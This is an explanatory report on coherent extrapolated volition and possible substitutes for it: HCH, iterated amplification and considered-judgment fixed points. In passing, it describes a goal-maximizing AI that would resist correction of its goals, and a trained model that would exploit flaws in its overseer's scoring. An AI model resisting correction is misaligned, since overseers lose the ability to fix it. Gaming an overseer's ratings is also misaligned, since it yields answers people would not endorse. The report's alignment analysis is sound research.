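# Iterated amplification, HCH, approval-directed agents and assistance games as workable substitutes for coherent extrapolated volition

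## Coherent extrapolated volition and the idea of specifying goals by a procedure

Indirect normativity is an approach to choosing the goals of an artificial intelligence (AI) in which designers specify a procedure for working out the goals, instead of the goals themselves, and the machine carries it out. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) for machines far more intelligent than people. Such a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had grown further together, to the extent that those wishes agree. CEV is a form of idealized deliberation, meaning reflection under better conditions than anyone actually has, and nobody knows how to compute its result. Other researchers have since proposed procedures that people could run or train, at least roughly,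 and that might serve some of the same purposes. Judging these procedures requires understanding what Yudkowsky wanted from CEV and how much he left unspecified.

### Why a written list of goals is risky

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a programmer who wants a machine to promote an ordinary human value such as happiness. The machine will choose whatever leads to the highest expected score, so the programmer has to find a scoring rule, called a reward function in machine learning, that represents happiness. A rule that looks right to its author may give the highest score to an outcome far from what the author intended. Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that learns to make people smile and ends up covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

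Better translation would not be enough. Yudkowsky suggests treating human motivation as a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, with a component for each of hundreds of drives. He adds that people don't really have utility functions, so the formula is already slightly inaccurate. If the programmers copied only the first ten components, the machine would give no weight to the rest and would sacrifice any of them for a slight gain in the first ten. It might, for example, protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty.

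With ordinary software, somebody would notice the mistake and correct it. A system that maximizes a fixed function has a reason to prevent the correction, because a version with different goals would do worse by its current function. The people who write the list may therefore get only one attempt, and they can be wrong about ethics as well as programming. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, the reference site where Yudkowsky set out his later views, illustrates this with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to optimize for glorious deaths in battle.

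Bostrom observes that every earlier age, including that of the Greeks, had glaring faults in its moral beliefs as well as in its conduct. There is no good reason to think the present is an exception, and he concludes that people today are probably "still labouring under one or more grave moral misconceptions". Indirect normativity is his response to the worry that "we may not know what we truly want". People supply a criterion, and the machine works out what it requires in concrete terms. He hands that part of the work to the machine because a mind better at cognitive work than humans might see past the errors and confusions in human thinking. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* gives the general form of the argument, which is that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human ones, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible.

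This seems right, but it is an argument only about beliefs. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could know exactly what people would want after long reflection and still make paperclips. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* says explicitly that such a machine is not mistaken about right and wrong, since it was never trying to do what is right. Deference helps only once the machine is working on the right question, and people have to supply that question. Arbital warns that "You can't just tell the AGI to compute what's 'right'" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with at least the breadth of human ability). Somebody has to replace the word "right" with something computable, and CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal for what that should be.

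### The text, clause by clause

In Yudkowsky's opening example, Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. You know that it is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's "decision". In another sense, Fred may be said to want box B, because he would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition". Extrapolating Fred's volition means using facts about him to work out what he would choose if he were better informed. CEV does this for all of humanity, and Yudkowsky's definition, which he labels poetic, is a series of short conditions that yield six features.

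The diamond case illustrates the condition that people "knew more", under which the machine corrects wishes based on factual mistakes.

Yudkowsky says explicitly that "thought faster" also covers thinking smarter. In his example, Fred plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought he would see a simpler way and prefer it. This kind of extrapolation, *better thinking*, needs a restriction that the 2004 phrase doesn't include. Some inputs change a mind without giving it any reason to change, such as Arbital's example of rotating spiral patterns that hack a human brain. Extrapolation should allow arguments that people would recognize as valid and exclude inputs like the spirals.

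The next condition is that people "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to be free of hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred who had grown in the way he hopes to would be horrified by it. This is *self-chosen growth*, and it matters that the person chooses its direction. Yudkowsky rejects a variant in which the programmers extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred, because that choice would rest on somebody's judgment that compassion is better, and he wants to extrapolate people's capacity to make such judgments.

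The extrapolation should also include *growth together with others*, as if people "had grown up farther together". People change their minds around other people, so Yudkowsky does not want to predict who each person would become after making every decision alone in a padded cell.

Two further conditions limit the machine to acting "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and where different people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". If the future depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet, the machine leaves the options open. The procedure includes the wishes of all living people (*counting everyone*), and how it weighs conflicting wishes is a large problem of its own. Yudkowsky justifies including everyone on grounds of modesty, since the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else. Including everyone also gives rival groups less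 to fight over.

CEV's definition ends with "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". The first half lets people's own views determine which of their desires should count. The second half lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an initial dynamic, a starting procedure meant "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Self-revision is also his answer to the problem of having only one attempt. If people's extrapolated wishes turn out to oppose the project, the system replaces itself with something they do want or shuts down in an orderly way, without the programmers having to add a separate rule.

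### What the text leaves undefined

Yudkowsky is open about the gaps in his description. The machine takes in Fred's brain state and its own knowledge, does "something complicated", and outputs Fred's volition. He points out that calling a program a volition-extrapolating dynamic doesn't make it one, since somebody could give that name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

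When asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky described an ideal for the machine to approximate: inserting new knowledge into a person's mind, having them think for a year, and looking at what their opinions would be after fifty years of growing up. Even as a thought experiment this is underspecified, because it doesn't say which facts come first or who explains them. The order might matter, and Yudkowsky allows for trying a second order of evaluation if the first gives no coherent answer. The designers also can't ask for whatever a wiser person would say, because they would have to define "wiser" first. In his example, you cannot ask which definition of the nonsense word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. You can only start from the present person, ask what that person would count as wisdom given more knowledge and thought, and repeat the exercise with the result. He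 accepts ("okay. Whatever.") that different starting definitions may lead to different stable endpoints.

Philosophers have long tolerated this vagueness. Arbital lists reflective equilibrium and ideal-advisor theories among CEV's nearest relatives. In reflective equilibrium, as described by John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit. The ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton base what is good for someone on the advice of an idealized version of that person. An engineer has to specify the details of the idealization, which a theory of what "good" means can leave open.

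The starting data are also unclear. Yudkowsky mentions a complete readout of a brain or an approximate model of a mind, which are two very different requirements. A six-month-old has a mind, but nothing in it is aimed at becoming an adult human, so extrapolating the infant's volition alone might produce a result no parent would accept. A model detailed enough to predict a person might also itself be a person, with its own interests. If the designers forbid such models, they may bias the forecast, a problem Yudkowsky deferred in 2004.

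Another question is when to stop extrapolating. Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by distance. At short distance, you would readily agree with the result once somebody explained it; at medium distance, you would need extended education and argument; at long distance, you would find it incomprehensible. He adds two more measures, spread (how unpredictable the result is) and muddle (how far the wishes contradict themselves). When these grow too large, the machine should suspend work or call a programmer rather than guess. He calls all of these quantities ad hoc and attaches no numbers to them. He suggests extrapolating far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without their long-distance selves vetoing the result, which is the closest he comes to a stopping rule.

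### Did Yudkowsky disown CEV?

Yudkowsky revised CEV in the essay itself but kept the basic proposal. Some online discussions claim that he considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because the essay includes the line "This essay is already obsolete!" Two lines earlier, he explains that he had confused CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a permanent arrangement to live under, a "Nice Place to Live". He fixed this by moving the rules about how much agreement justifies how much interference, mostly from the starting procedure to the living arrangement. He warned that he might scrap CEV in 2005, but in a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still referred readers to the document and insisted that programmers should not impress their own values on a machine.

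The recommended time to attempt CEV did change. Arbital's article presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with an extremely advanced AGI, provided its makers are extremely confident they can align it with a complicated target. The article calls CEV far too hard for a first project, because a CEV machine would act on its own with no fixed end to its mission, and its goal refers back to itself. Even "know more" is a value-laden phrase, so the builders would probably have to teach a machine to understand what they mean before they could ask it for CEV. The article recommends starting with a Task AGI, a system for limited jobs, and treats CEV as something a project's members might agree in advance to try with their second AI. In a note from 2023 Yudkowsky went further and wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways", even with a long time to deliberate.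 The article's short statement of CEV keeps knowledge, argument and self-knowledge from the original but omits growing up together.

### Stand-ins, and three tests for them

If CEV has to wait for a mature technology, anyone who builds a powerful system before then needs a stand-in, which is a procedure that people can run or train and that aims to serve the purpose of idealized deliberation. This report considers four. In HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can get help in the same way. Iterated amplification trains a model to approximate HCH. An approval-directed agent takes the action that its overseer would rate highest after consideration. The overseer is the person, with or without AI help, whose answers or ratings guide the system. In an assistance game, the machine serves a principal, the person whose preferences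 count, and has to learn those preferences because only the principal knows them.

The same three tests apply to each proposal: whether anyone can specify it precisely, whether anyone can compute or train it, and whether people would endorse its answers after idealized deliberation.

A city's decision on whether to ban a new recreational drug illustrates how CEV would work. The machine would correct the residents' false beliefs, since some supporters of a ban wrongly think the drug kills and some users wrongly think they can stop. It would extrapolate what both groups would want if they had longer to think. If a user craved the drug but wished he didn't, it would tend to favour the wish, as with Fred's hatred. It would also work out how the residents would persuade one another. Because CEV is based on all of humanity, the machine would include the extrapolated wishes of people who have never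 heard of the city. It might find that people would rather settle such questions by a vote, without the machine's involvement.

The first problem is that the 2004 text does not specify how far to extrapolate, so two teams of engineers could follow it faithfully and build machines that reach different conclusions. One machine might extrapolate a short distance and find that residents would want the ban once they had seen the addiction figures. The other might continue until people regard altering their own moods as routine, and find that they would not want it.

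Computing the extrapolation is no easier. Yudkowsky hopes that a rough estimate for a whole population would be enough. For example, the machine might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. He may be right, but that confidence would need some basis, and nobody can run the perfect extrapolation even once to check the estimates.

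CEV passes the test of endorsement by definition, since its answer is whatever idealized deliberation would arrive at. This is of little use to the city, which has no independent way to tell a correct output from a faulty one. Yudkowsky considers a Last Judge, a single tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only go or stop. But an ancient Greek judge would have been horrified by a future without glorious deaths in battle, so the check would have brought back the judgment that CEV was supposed to improve on.

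A stand-in for CEV has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The city could appoint a health officer, give her some research assistants and a week, and adopt whatever she concludes. Anyone can write that procedure down and carry it out. But we don't know whether the residents would endorse her answer after the kind of reflection CEV describes, and a week with a few assistants allows much less reflection than fifty years of growing up. HCH starts with the same officer and gives her much more help.

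## HCH: a person who can consult copies of themselves

HCH grew out of an earlier attempt by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), to define a machine's goal without vague terms. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed that, to his knowledge, he had given the first precise specification of a goal that is "not terrible", meaning that a machine could pursue it without restrictions and nothing terrible would obviously follow. He did not claim to have solved the problem.

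### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano's definition begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain. The designers supply brain scans and define the person as whatever model a brute-force search would find to explain the scans, so they don't write the model themselves. Next they define a computer with no limit on memory or speed, which is easy because the textbook definition of a computer has no such limits. In the hypothetical, the person sits at this computer, spends centuries if necessary working out what is good, and writes down a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. The real machine's goal is to score well by that rule.

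Nobody actually runs this process. The person and the computer exist only in a definition, and the machine has to reason about what the person would write, much as a mathematician can reason about a number too large to work out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) makes the comparison with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to define but is very hard to compute.

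In *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano adds that the person might output a single number instead of a rule, and the machine would try to make that number as high as possible. The machine's actions can affect the number, even though it is the result of a calculation, because the person has unlimited computing power to simulate the machine, see what it does, and choose the number accordingly. They could, for example, give a high number only if the machine replaces itself with a better design.

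A reader in the same discussion worried that a person kidnapped and locked in a box for life to decide whether to cure Brad of cancer might go mad after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the prisoner in his version has an extraordinary computer, and would probably start by building a pleasant place to work and filling it with colleagues, perhaps emulations of other people. The reader still worried that someone with total control of their surroundings might create an attractive companion and never return to the question about Brad.

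Christiano's own worry was that anyone who finds themselves next to an apparently infinitely powerful computer will realize they are in a hypothetical situation. He expected this discovery to change his views about how much people in hypotheticals matter morally. Another reader argued that this worry is serious because, if people's real values turn out to be partly selfish, the simulated people may tell the machine to serve them instead of the biological humans who built it. So the conditions meant to improve the person's reflection also give the person new interests.

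A machine could also have a precise definition of the person without knowing anything about them. One critic imagined that the designers give the machine only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition would be just as precise, because a computer without limits could try every possible scan until one matched. Yet no real machine could learn from the fingerprint that the person objects to torture. The critic suspected that raw brain scans would be nearly as useless to a machine with modest computing power. Christiano answered that the machine could notice how well humans predict each other and borrow their models, or just ask. The critic doubted that asking would help when nobody can formalize "torture". Christiano later came to see the machine's lack of knowledge about the person as a more basic problem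 with the 2012 version than the strangeness of the hypothetical person.

Part of the difficulty is that the person has to score entire possible worlds. In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay hosted on Arbital, Christiano suggests replacing U(w), how good he would judge the world w to be after an idealized process of reflection, with U′(a), how good he would judge the action a to be after the same process. To evaluate whole worlds, people might have to think so hard that they become very different from who they are today, whereas actions are "close to home". The reflecting person also needs to be only as wise as the machine they guide, because it makes no difference whether they could foresee a wonderful consequence of an action if the machine cannot.

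This still leaves "an idealized process of reflection" undefined, and Christiano's next idea was a way of defining it.

### Considered judgment as a fixed point

The answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many others. For example, the length of a flight depends on the weather and the competence of the crew, which in turn depends on each of its members. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano asks what he would conclude about a question if he could first learn the right answer to every related question he could think of.

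Christiano stores questions and answers as computer files of at most one gigabyte each. A person has a few days to answer a question Q. They may write programs, run experiments or talk to a friend. They may also call a function J, which reads any question and immediately returns an answer. Christiano calls the resulting function R^J, so R^J(Q) is the answer the person gives to Q when they can call J. R^J should be at least as good as J, because the person can always repeat J's answer. When J = R^J, another few days of thought with J's help would not change J's answers, and J reflects the person's considered judgment. This condition expresses a single-person version of Rawls and Goodman's reflective equilibrium as an equation.

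Such a J may not exist unless its answers can be random. Suppose there is only one yes-or-no question, and the person calls J on it and then gives the opposite answer. If J always returns yes, the person answers no, and vice versa, so no deterministic J equals R^J. If J instead returns yes with probability p, the person answers yes with probability 1 − p. These are equal when p = 1/2, so a J that answers by tossing a fair coin is a fixed point of the map from J to R^J.

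Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this always works. It says that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set (a solid ball, for instance) into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The one-gigabyte limit makes the number of possible questions and answers finite, so a random J is a long list of probabilities, and the set of all such lists is closed, bounded and convex. Because the person can make only a limited number of calls in a few days, the chance of each final answer is a sum of products of these probabilities and varies continuously with them. Some J therefore equals its own R^J.

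The theorem doesn't guarantee that J is unique. If we replace the contrary person with a trusting one who repeats whatever J returns, then R^J = J for every J. A J that always answers yes, one that always answers no, and every mixture of the two would all count as this person's considered judgment. Such trust isn't necessarily foolish, since sensible people defer to expert advice all the time, but here the person is deferring only to their own answer.

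Christiano describes a method of searching for the best plan. A person finds a candidate, asks J "What is the best plan?", and keeps whichever of the two plans looks better. Suppose they find the best plan unaided with some small probability ε, and J returns it with probability p. They end up with it unless both attempts fail, so at a fixed point p = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − p). This simplifies to εp = ε, so p = 1 even if ε is one in a billion. Christiano calls the method dangerous. The danger is that "best" here means whichever plan the person would prefer on reading it, so the method would also be certain to return a plan that is irresistible but not good, even if the person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it unaided.

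Christiano's extreme case is a "virus", an answer V that leads anyone who reads it to answer any question with V. If J returns V to everything, and people always call J before answering, then R^J also returns V to everything. The equation then holds, and V is their considered judgment on all subjects. Christiano thinks this is unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions without calling J, and partly because it's unclear that any such V exists. He is more concerned about weaker versions, in which answers with unexpected effects spread through a network of related questions without copying themselves perfectly. He hopes people could catch these by checking each step at enormous length, including whether reading each answer might lead them into a mistake. This helps only if the checks remove errors faster than they introduce them.

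If checking fails, Christiano's fallback is to allow only well-founded sets of questions, in which every chain of questions ends at one the person can answer without further help. In his chess example, the person finds out whether White can force a win from some position by listing White's moves and asking J whether White wins from each resulting position with Black to play. Each of those questions leads to others, until at checkmate the person reports the result. Correct answers at checkmate then give correct answers one move earlier, and so on back to the first position. The person also has to rule out games that loop, because otherwise J could assign any value to the loop and still satisfy the equation. With well-founded questions, only one set of answers is possible, so V cannot arise.

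Even so, the quality of a fixed point depends on the person it belongs to. Christiano points out that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and an adult with a few seconds per question would do little better. He thinks there may be a threshold, since adults know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and, given a few days, can use the answer. This seems plausible in mathematics and chess, since an adult with perfect help on each position would play perfectly and the four-year-old would still lose. We have much less evidence that ordinary adults are above the threshold on moral questions, because there is no clear test of a right answer, as checkmate is in chess. Christiano replies that considered judgment would at least be much wiser than people are now, even if a smarter version of us would find it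 inadequate.

### From the equation to HCH

In 2016 Christiano named the idea and described it more simply. A person has access to a machine that answers each question by perfectly imitating what the person would answer if they had access to the machine. The person can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on. Yudkowsky suggested the recursive acronym "Humans Consulting HCH". In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano calls it "our best precisely specified model for 'a human's enlightened judgment'", and also "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors.

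The machine in this description is J, and "perfect imitation" is the equation J = R^J. Most people find it easier to picture a tree, with one person at the top, copies below who answer that person's questions, and more copies below those. HCH is a family of procedures, because somebody has to choose the person and how long each copy gets, and careful people with a week each may give different answers from tired people with ten minutes each. But a designer can write both choices down, so HCH does well on the test of precise specification, much better than CEV. It still depends on a definition of "perfectly imitating", which would require either something like the brain model of 2012 or an actual predictor.

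A branch of the tree ends when a copy answers without asking further questions. Nothing in the definition forces this to happen, so any implementation needs a limit. Ought, a research organization founded to test whether this kind of delegation works, describes one in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each worker has 15 minutes per task, and the whole tree has a total of n calls. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound. Asked for 351 × 5019, the top worker might ask for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and add the replies to get 1,761,669. The worker gives each question part of the call budget and gets back any calls it doesn't use. If the worker has ten calls left and allows the first question up to four, but it uses only one, nine remain. A worker with a budget of zero has to answer from what they already know.

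A budget guarantees that the tree finishes, but the answer may not converge as the budget grows. Suppose the contrary person from the coin example says yes when they have no calls and must answer unaided. With one call, they ask a copy the same question, hear yes, and say no. With two, they hear no and say yes. The answer flips each time the budget grows by one. So "HCH's answer" makes sense as a limit only for people who ask questions sensibly, and their judgment about when to stop asking is part of the procedure.

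A person waiting for copies who are waiting for other copies would run out of time, so the definition pauses each person while they wait. Real workers can't be paused, so Ought prefers to have a different worker take over each time a reply comes back. The new worker relies on written notes, so any thoughts the previous worker hadn't written down are lost.

In the basic version, each copy receives one question and returns one answer, and both must be short enough for a person to read in the time available. This fails even on simple tasks such as sorting a list of a million items, because the first person would have to read the whole list. *Strong HCH* removes the restriction in two ways. Copies can pass references to things they haven't read, for example by giving another copy a pointer to a book and asking for a summary. They can also hold a conversation. After a copy replies, the questioner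 keeps a reference to that copy's state at the end of the reply, and can send it a follow-up question or return to an earlier state and ask something else.

Neither version can be run as defined, so Christiano adds variants for systems that might exist. HCH^P is what a prediction algorithm P predicts a person would say after consulting HCH^P. If the city's health officer asked P a question, P would predict the answer she would reach if she could ask P further questions, so one prediction replaces the whole tree beneath her. HCH^P is easier to build than a prediction of the ideal HCH, but Christiano expects its predictions to be worse because the imagined officer gets help from the flawed P instead of from perfect copies.

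Max-HCH^A uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, A, which learns to produce whatever earns a high score. Max-HCH^A outputs the answer that a person who can consult max-HCH^A would score most highly. Christiano says in Arbital that it would probably be better to maximize the score that HCH itself would give, but nobody can get a score from an infinite tree, so A would have no feedback to learn from. A real officer who can consult the current version of the system can provide that feedback. However, A then looks for answers she will rate highly, which may not be answers she would ever have given.

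At best, these variants would be as capable as the algorithm inside them, but no more so, and would still reflect the person's enlightened judgment. Christiano's intuition is that max-HCH^A could probably match the algorithm, but he doubts that HCH^P could. He also thinks that the more guarded the person is about what they will read and believe, the safer but less capable the system becomes. Training a model to approximate HCH adds further difficulties.

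### Buying a house with an army of copies

In a 2021 exchange about HCH, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explained its appeal using the example of choosing where to buy a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety and price. With unlimited time, she would visit them all. With many copies of herself, she could send one to examine each feature of each neighbourhood, have others combine the findings into a judgment of the neighbourhood, and have still others compare neighbourhoods two at a time in a knockout tournament.

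Suppose there are 200 cities with 24 neighbourhoods each and 24 features per neighbourhood. That makes 200 × 24 × 24 = 115,200 questions at the bottom of the tree. Above them are 200 × 24 = 4,800 summaries, one for each neighbourhood. A knockout tournament eliminates one neighbourhood per match, so finding the winner takes 4,799 comparisons. The total is 124,799 tasks. At one hour per task and 2,000 working hours per year, they would take one person about 62 years, longer than most careers.

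With enough copies, the decision takes 15 hours rather than 62 years, because the copies at the bottom all work at once, and so do the ones writing summaries. The copy at the top judges only the final of the tournament, which needs 13 rounds because 12 can handle only 4,096 neighbourhoods.

The example is persuasive partly because much of house-hunting divides neatly into separate tasks. One copy can measure how safe a street is without knowing what houses cost there. Other parts of the decision are harder to separate. The buyer might put up with a long commute to live in a town where she had friends, or she might realize after visiting fifty neighbourhoods that she doesn't want to leave her present one. A single buyer who spent years looking would learn this sort of thing about herself. In the tree, a copy has to think of asking about it, and the copy who inspects the price per square foot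 in one suburb is unlikely to. The person at the top could set aside a few thousand copies to look for questions that everyone else has missed, but it is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether that would be enough.

### Is HCH the same as one person thinking for a long time?

The house example was a reply to a critic who asked where people got the idea that HCH gives the same benefits as a human thinking for a very long time. The critic saw no reason to expect this, and after hearing the example concluded that the idea depends on assuming that problems factor, meaning that people can split them into parts small enough for separate workers. Defenders of HCH agreed, and said that if HCH is to help control an AI, the problem that most needs to factor is judging how good the AI's proposed action is.

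Christiano said that he did mean HCH would be like long thinking if everything went well, and that nobody knows whether it will. He also questioned the comparison, because it isn't clear what "a human thinking for 10,000 years" means, and HCH is one attempt to define the phrase. Neither HCH nor an actual person who lived for 10,000 years would be guaranteed to keep the values they started with, although people tend to assume that the person would.

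Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, conceded more, saying that the equivalence doesn't have to be literally true. He thought HCH needs only the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert, and that the image of one person thinking for ages mostly serves to make that claim feel plausible. The critic found this much more reasonable, and the two agreed that the comparison with long thinking had wrongly suggested that the tree and the single thinker have the same structure.

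The critic seems to be right about structure. A person who studies for ten years learns things that they couldn't explain in a page of notes. Someone in an earlier discussion of HCH objected that one day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus, and in a tree of one-day copies nobody gets a second day. Every copy has the knowledge the person had at the start, plus whatever they can read before they have to answer. Ought describes an arrangement closer to one person thinking for a long time, in which workers take turns at one problem and each leaves notes for the next. But it has the same bottleneck, since the next worker has to understand the notes in 15 minutes.

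Ought points out that a system with recursion and pointers can compute anything a computer can, because each worker can carry out one step of any program by looking at one symbol and following a rule. In principle, a large enough tree could run a program that simulates a brilliant mathematician over fifty years. But this offers little reassurance, because a copy who replaces a 0 with a 1 on instruction isn't exercising any judgment about mathematics. The output would express the person's judgment only in the sense that they chose to trust the program. The tree would also need to obtain that program first.

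HCH has one advantage over the long thinker, which is that it is less likely to turn the person into someone else. The man in the box goes mad after ten years, and the person with the infinite computer may lose interest in the real world. In HCH every copy starts fresh and works for a few days at most, so it has no time to drift. This is also why HCH is bad at learning. A version that learned well without changing the person would be better, but it's hard to see what that could be, since people often learn important things by being changed by them.

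Adam Shimi, who joined the 2021 exchange, observed that the long-thinking claim was there from the start. Christiano introduced HCH as a specification of enlightened judgment, and his earlier definition of considered judgment gives the person days to think. Shimi also compared HCH and CEV as kinds of proposal, a comparison he develops in *Epistemology of HCH*. CEV's definition directly states properties of the answer, such as being what people would decide if they had thought for longer. HCH is defined by a process, which is much more concrete, but someone must then argue that the process has those properties.

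This explains why people argue about the two proposals so differently. CEV's answer is by definition what people would endorse on reflection, but someone can always object that HCH's answer is not. The health officer might consult a million copies of herself and still recommend something that the city's residents would reject after proper reflection, and this would be a correct output of HCH. However, critics can investigate HCH by putting workers into small trees and seeing which problems they manage to split up, or by showing that a particular kind of question leads to a bad fixed point. An argument that HCH's answers deserve endorsement could therefore turn out to be false, and CEV's builders would face the same risk once they chose an actual method of extrapolation.

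### Which features of CEV survive

*Better thinking* is the feature that HCH preserves best. No copy is smarter than the original person, but together the copies can consider far more possibilities and check each other's steps. The officer could assign each argument for the drug ban to copies who work on nothing else.

HCH provides some of the *more knowledge* that CEV calls for. The copies can work out the consequences of what the person already knows, and look things up if the rules allow it. They can't know what nobody has measured, such as the exact weight of Mars, which is Christiano's example in Arbital. He doesn't think this limitation matters much, because when the question is what a machine should do and the facts are missing, the right answer may be "an experiment". Still, CEV draws on everything a superintelligence knows, including facts people would never think to ask about, while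 the officer gets answers only to questions that some copy of her raises.

HCH also leaves some room for the procedure to revise itself. When asked what the machine should do next, the person could answer that it should stop using HCH and switch to something better. CEV's definition includes this possibility, whereas in HCH it depends on one person deciding to recommend it.

HCH mostly loses *self-chosen growth*. CEV would leave out Fred's plan to kill Steve, because Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred. In HCH, Fred consults a thousand copies of himself, all of whom hate Steve and tell themselves that they are protecting others. One of them might ask what a Fred without hatred would say, and the answer might be good enough to change the decision. But the procedure doesn't make any of them ask, and they have a motive not to.

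Consulting copies is no substitute for *growth together with others*. Christiano's rules allow a person to talk to a friend, but nearly all the conversation in the tree is between copies of one person, with the same upbringing and blind spots. The copies are therefore only a partial improvement on the isolation of Yudkowsky's padded cell.

HCH drops *counting everyone* altogether. The officer can ask her copies what the city's residents want, and a conscientious officer would, but the residents' wishes affect the answer only because she cares about them. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes the same complaint about the 2012 proposal's use of a single brain. It argues that the choice of brain would be extremely controversial, and that simulating many people and looking for a consensus would bring the proposal closer to CEV, which it prefers for its "more democratic flavor". HCH doesn't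 specify who the officer should be, so somebody has to choose her before it can begin.

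## Iterated amplification: training a model towards HCH

Iterated amplification gives the city's health officer copies of a machine-learning model, because nobody can give her a million copies of herself. It trains the model to answer as she does when the copies help her, then repeats the process with the improved model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the method and tested it on small problems.

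### The training loop

H is the officer and X is the current model. H receives a question, such as whether a ban would reduce deaths from the drug. She splits it into sub-questions, gives each one to a separate copy of X, reads the replies and writes an answer. This step is *amplification*, and the paper writes Amplify^H(X) for the system made up of H and the copies. In the next step, *distillation*, the designers train X to produce the same answer without H or the other copies. H then answers new questions with help from the improved X.

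X starts out answering at random, so H has to answer unaided. She can still manage some easy questions, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and X learns to answer the harder ones too. Nobody needs to know the right answer to a hard question in advance. The method only requires that H with several copies of X does better than one copy alone, and the improvement can be small. Christiano and colleagues think X would still have something to learn from if ten copies together did 10% better than one.

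A person is too slow to answer every training question, so the designers train a second model, H′, to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how she would combine the replies. H′ then carries out most of the amplification, and H answers enough questions to keep H′ accurate. She has to keep answering questions throughout training because X keeps changing, so H′ receives replies unlike the earlier ones.

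### Imitation, reward and the limit of the loop

Distillation by imitation trains X to reproduce the answers of Amplify^H(X). If this works perfectly, each round sets Aₙ₊₁ = R^(Aₙ), where Aₙ is the model after n rounds and R^A, as with considered judgment, is the answers H gives when she can call A. If A₀ is useless, A₁ answers like H alone, and A₂ answers like H with helpers who have no helpers of their own. If H asks two sub-questions each time, Aₙ matches a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people. Seventeen rounds give 131,071 people, more than the 124,799 tasks in Cotra's search for a house.

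If another round would leave a model unchanged, the model satisfies A = R^A, the equation that defines HCH. HCH is the limit of imitation in this sense, if the loop converges. The loop never converges with the contrary person from the coin example, and it never improves on A₀ with the trusting person. Real training also adds some error in each round, so at best the loop approaches HCH^P, in which the officer consults flawed predictions of herself.

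Distillation can also use reinforcement learning instead of imitation. X proposes answers, H and her copies score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The limit is then max-HCH^A, and X may find answers that exploit mistakes in H's scoring. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but they suspect that many important applications would use a learned reward. People may therefore end up building a version whose limit is not HCH.

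### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that reached superhuman strength at Go using only games against itself. The program learns a function p, which predicts the move it will eventually choose in a position, and a function v, which predicts who will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by p and v. Training then adjusts p to predict the result of the search directly. A better p makes the next search stronger, which gives p a better target. The search corresponds to H working with her copies of X, and p corresponds to X.

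AlphaGo Zero differs from amplification in that the rules of Go determine who won, and v learns from those results. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the essay, said that this keeps p grounded in reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another reader suggested that amplification is grounded too, because at the bottom of the tree the person answers without consulting a model. Steiner accepted this for the collection of training data. But a simulated game of Go has a winner even when both sides move at random, while copies of X consulting each other get no comparable signal. OpenAI drew the same distinction when it announced its researchers' 2018 paper, saying that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification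 has to build one.

Some mistakes are much harder to find without a win condition. If p undervalues a type of position, the program will lose games because of it, and the results will tend to correct the fault. But if X undervalues what drug users say about their own lives, H's copies of X will give her reports with the same bias, she will rely on them in her answer, and X will train on that answer. She may notice the bias, but nothing outside the loop forces her to.

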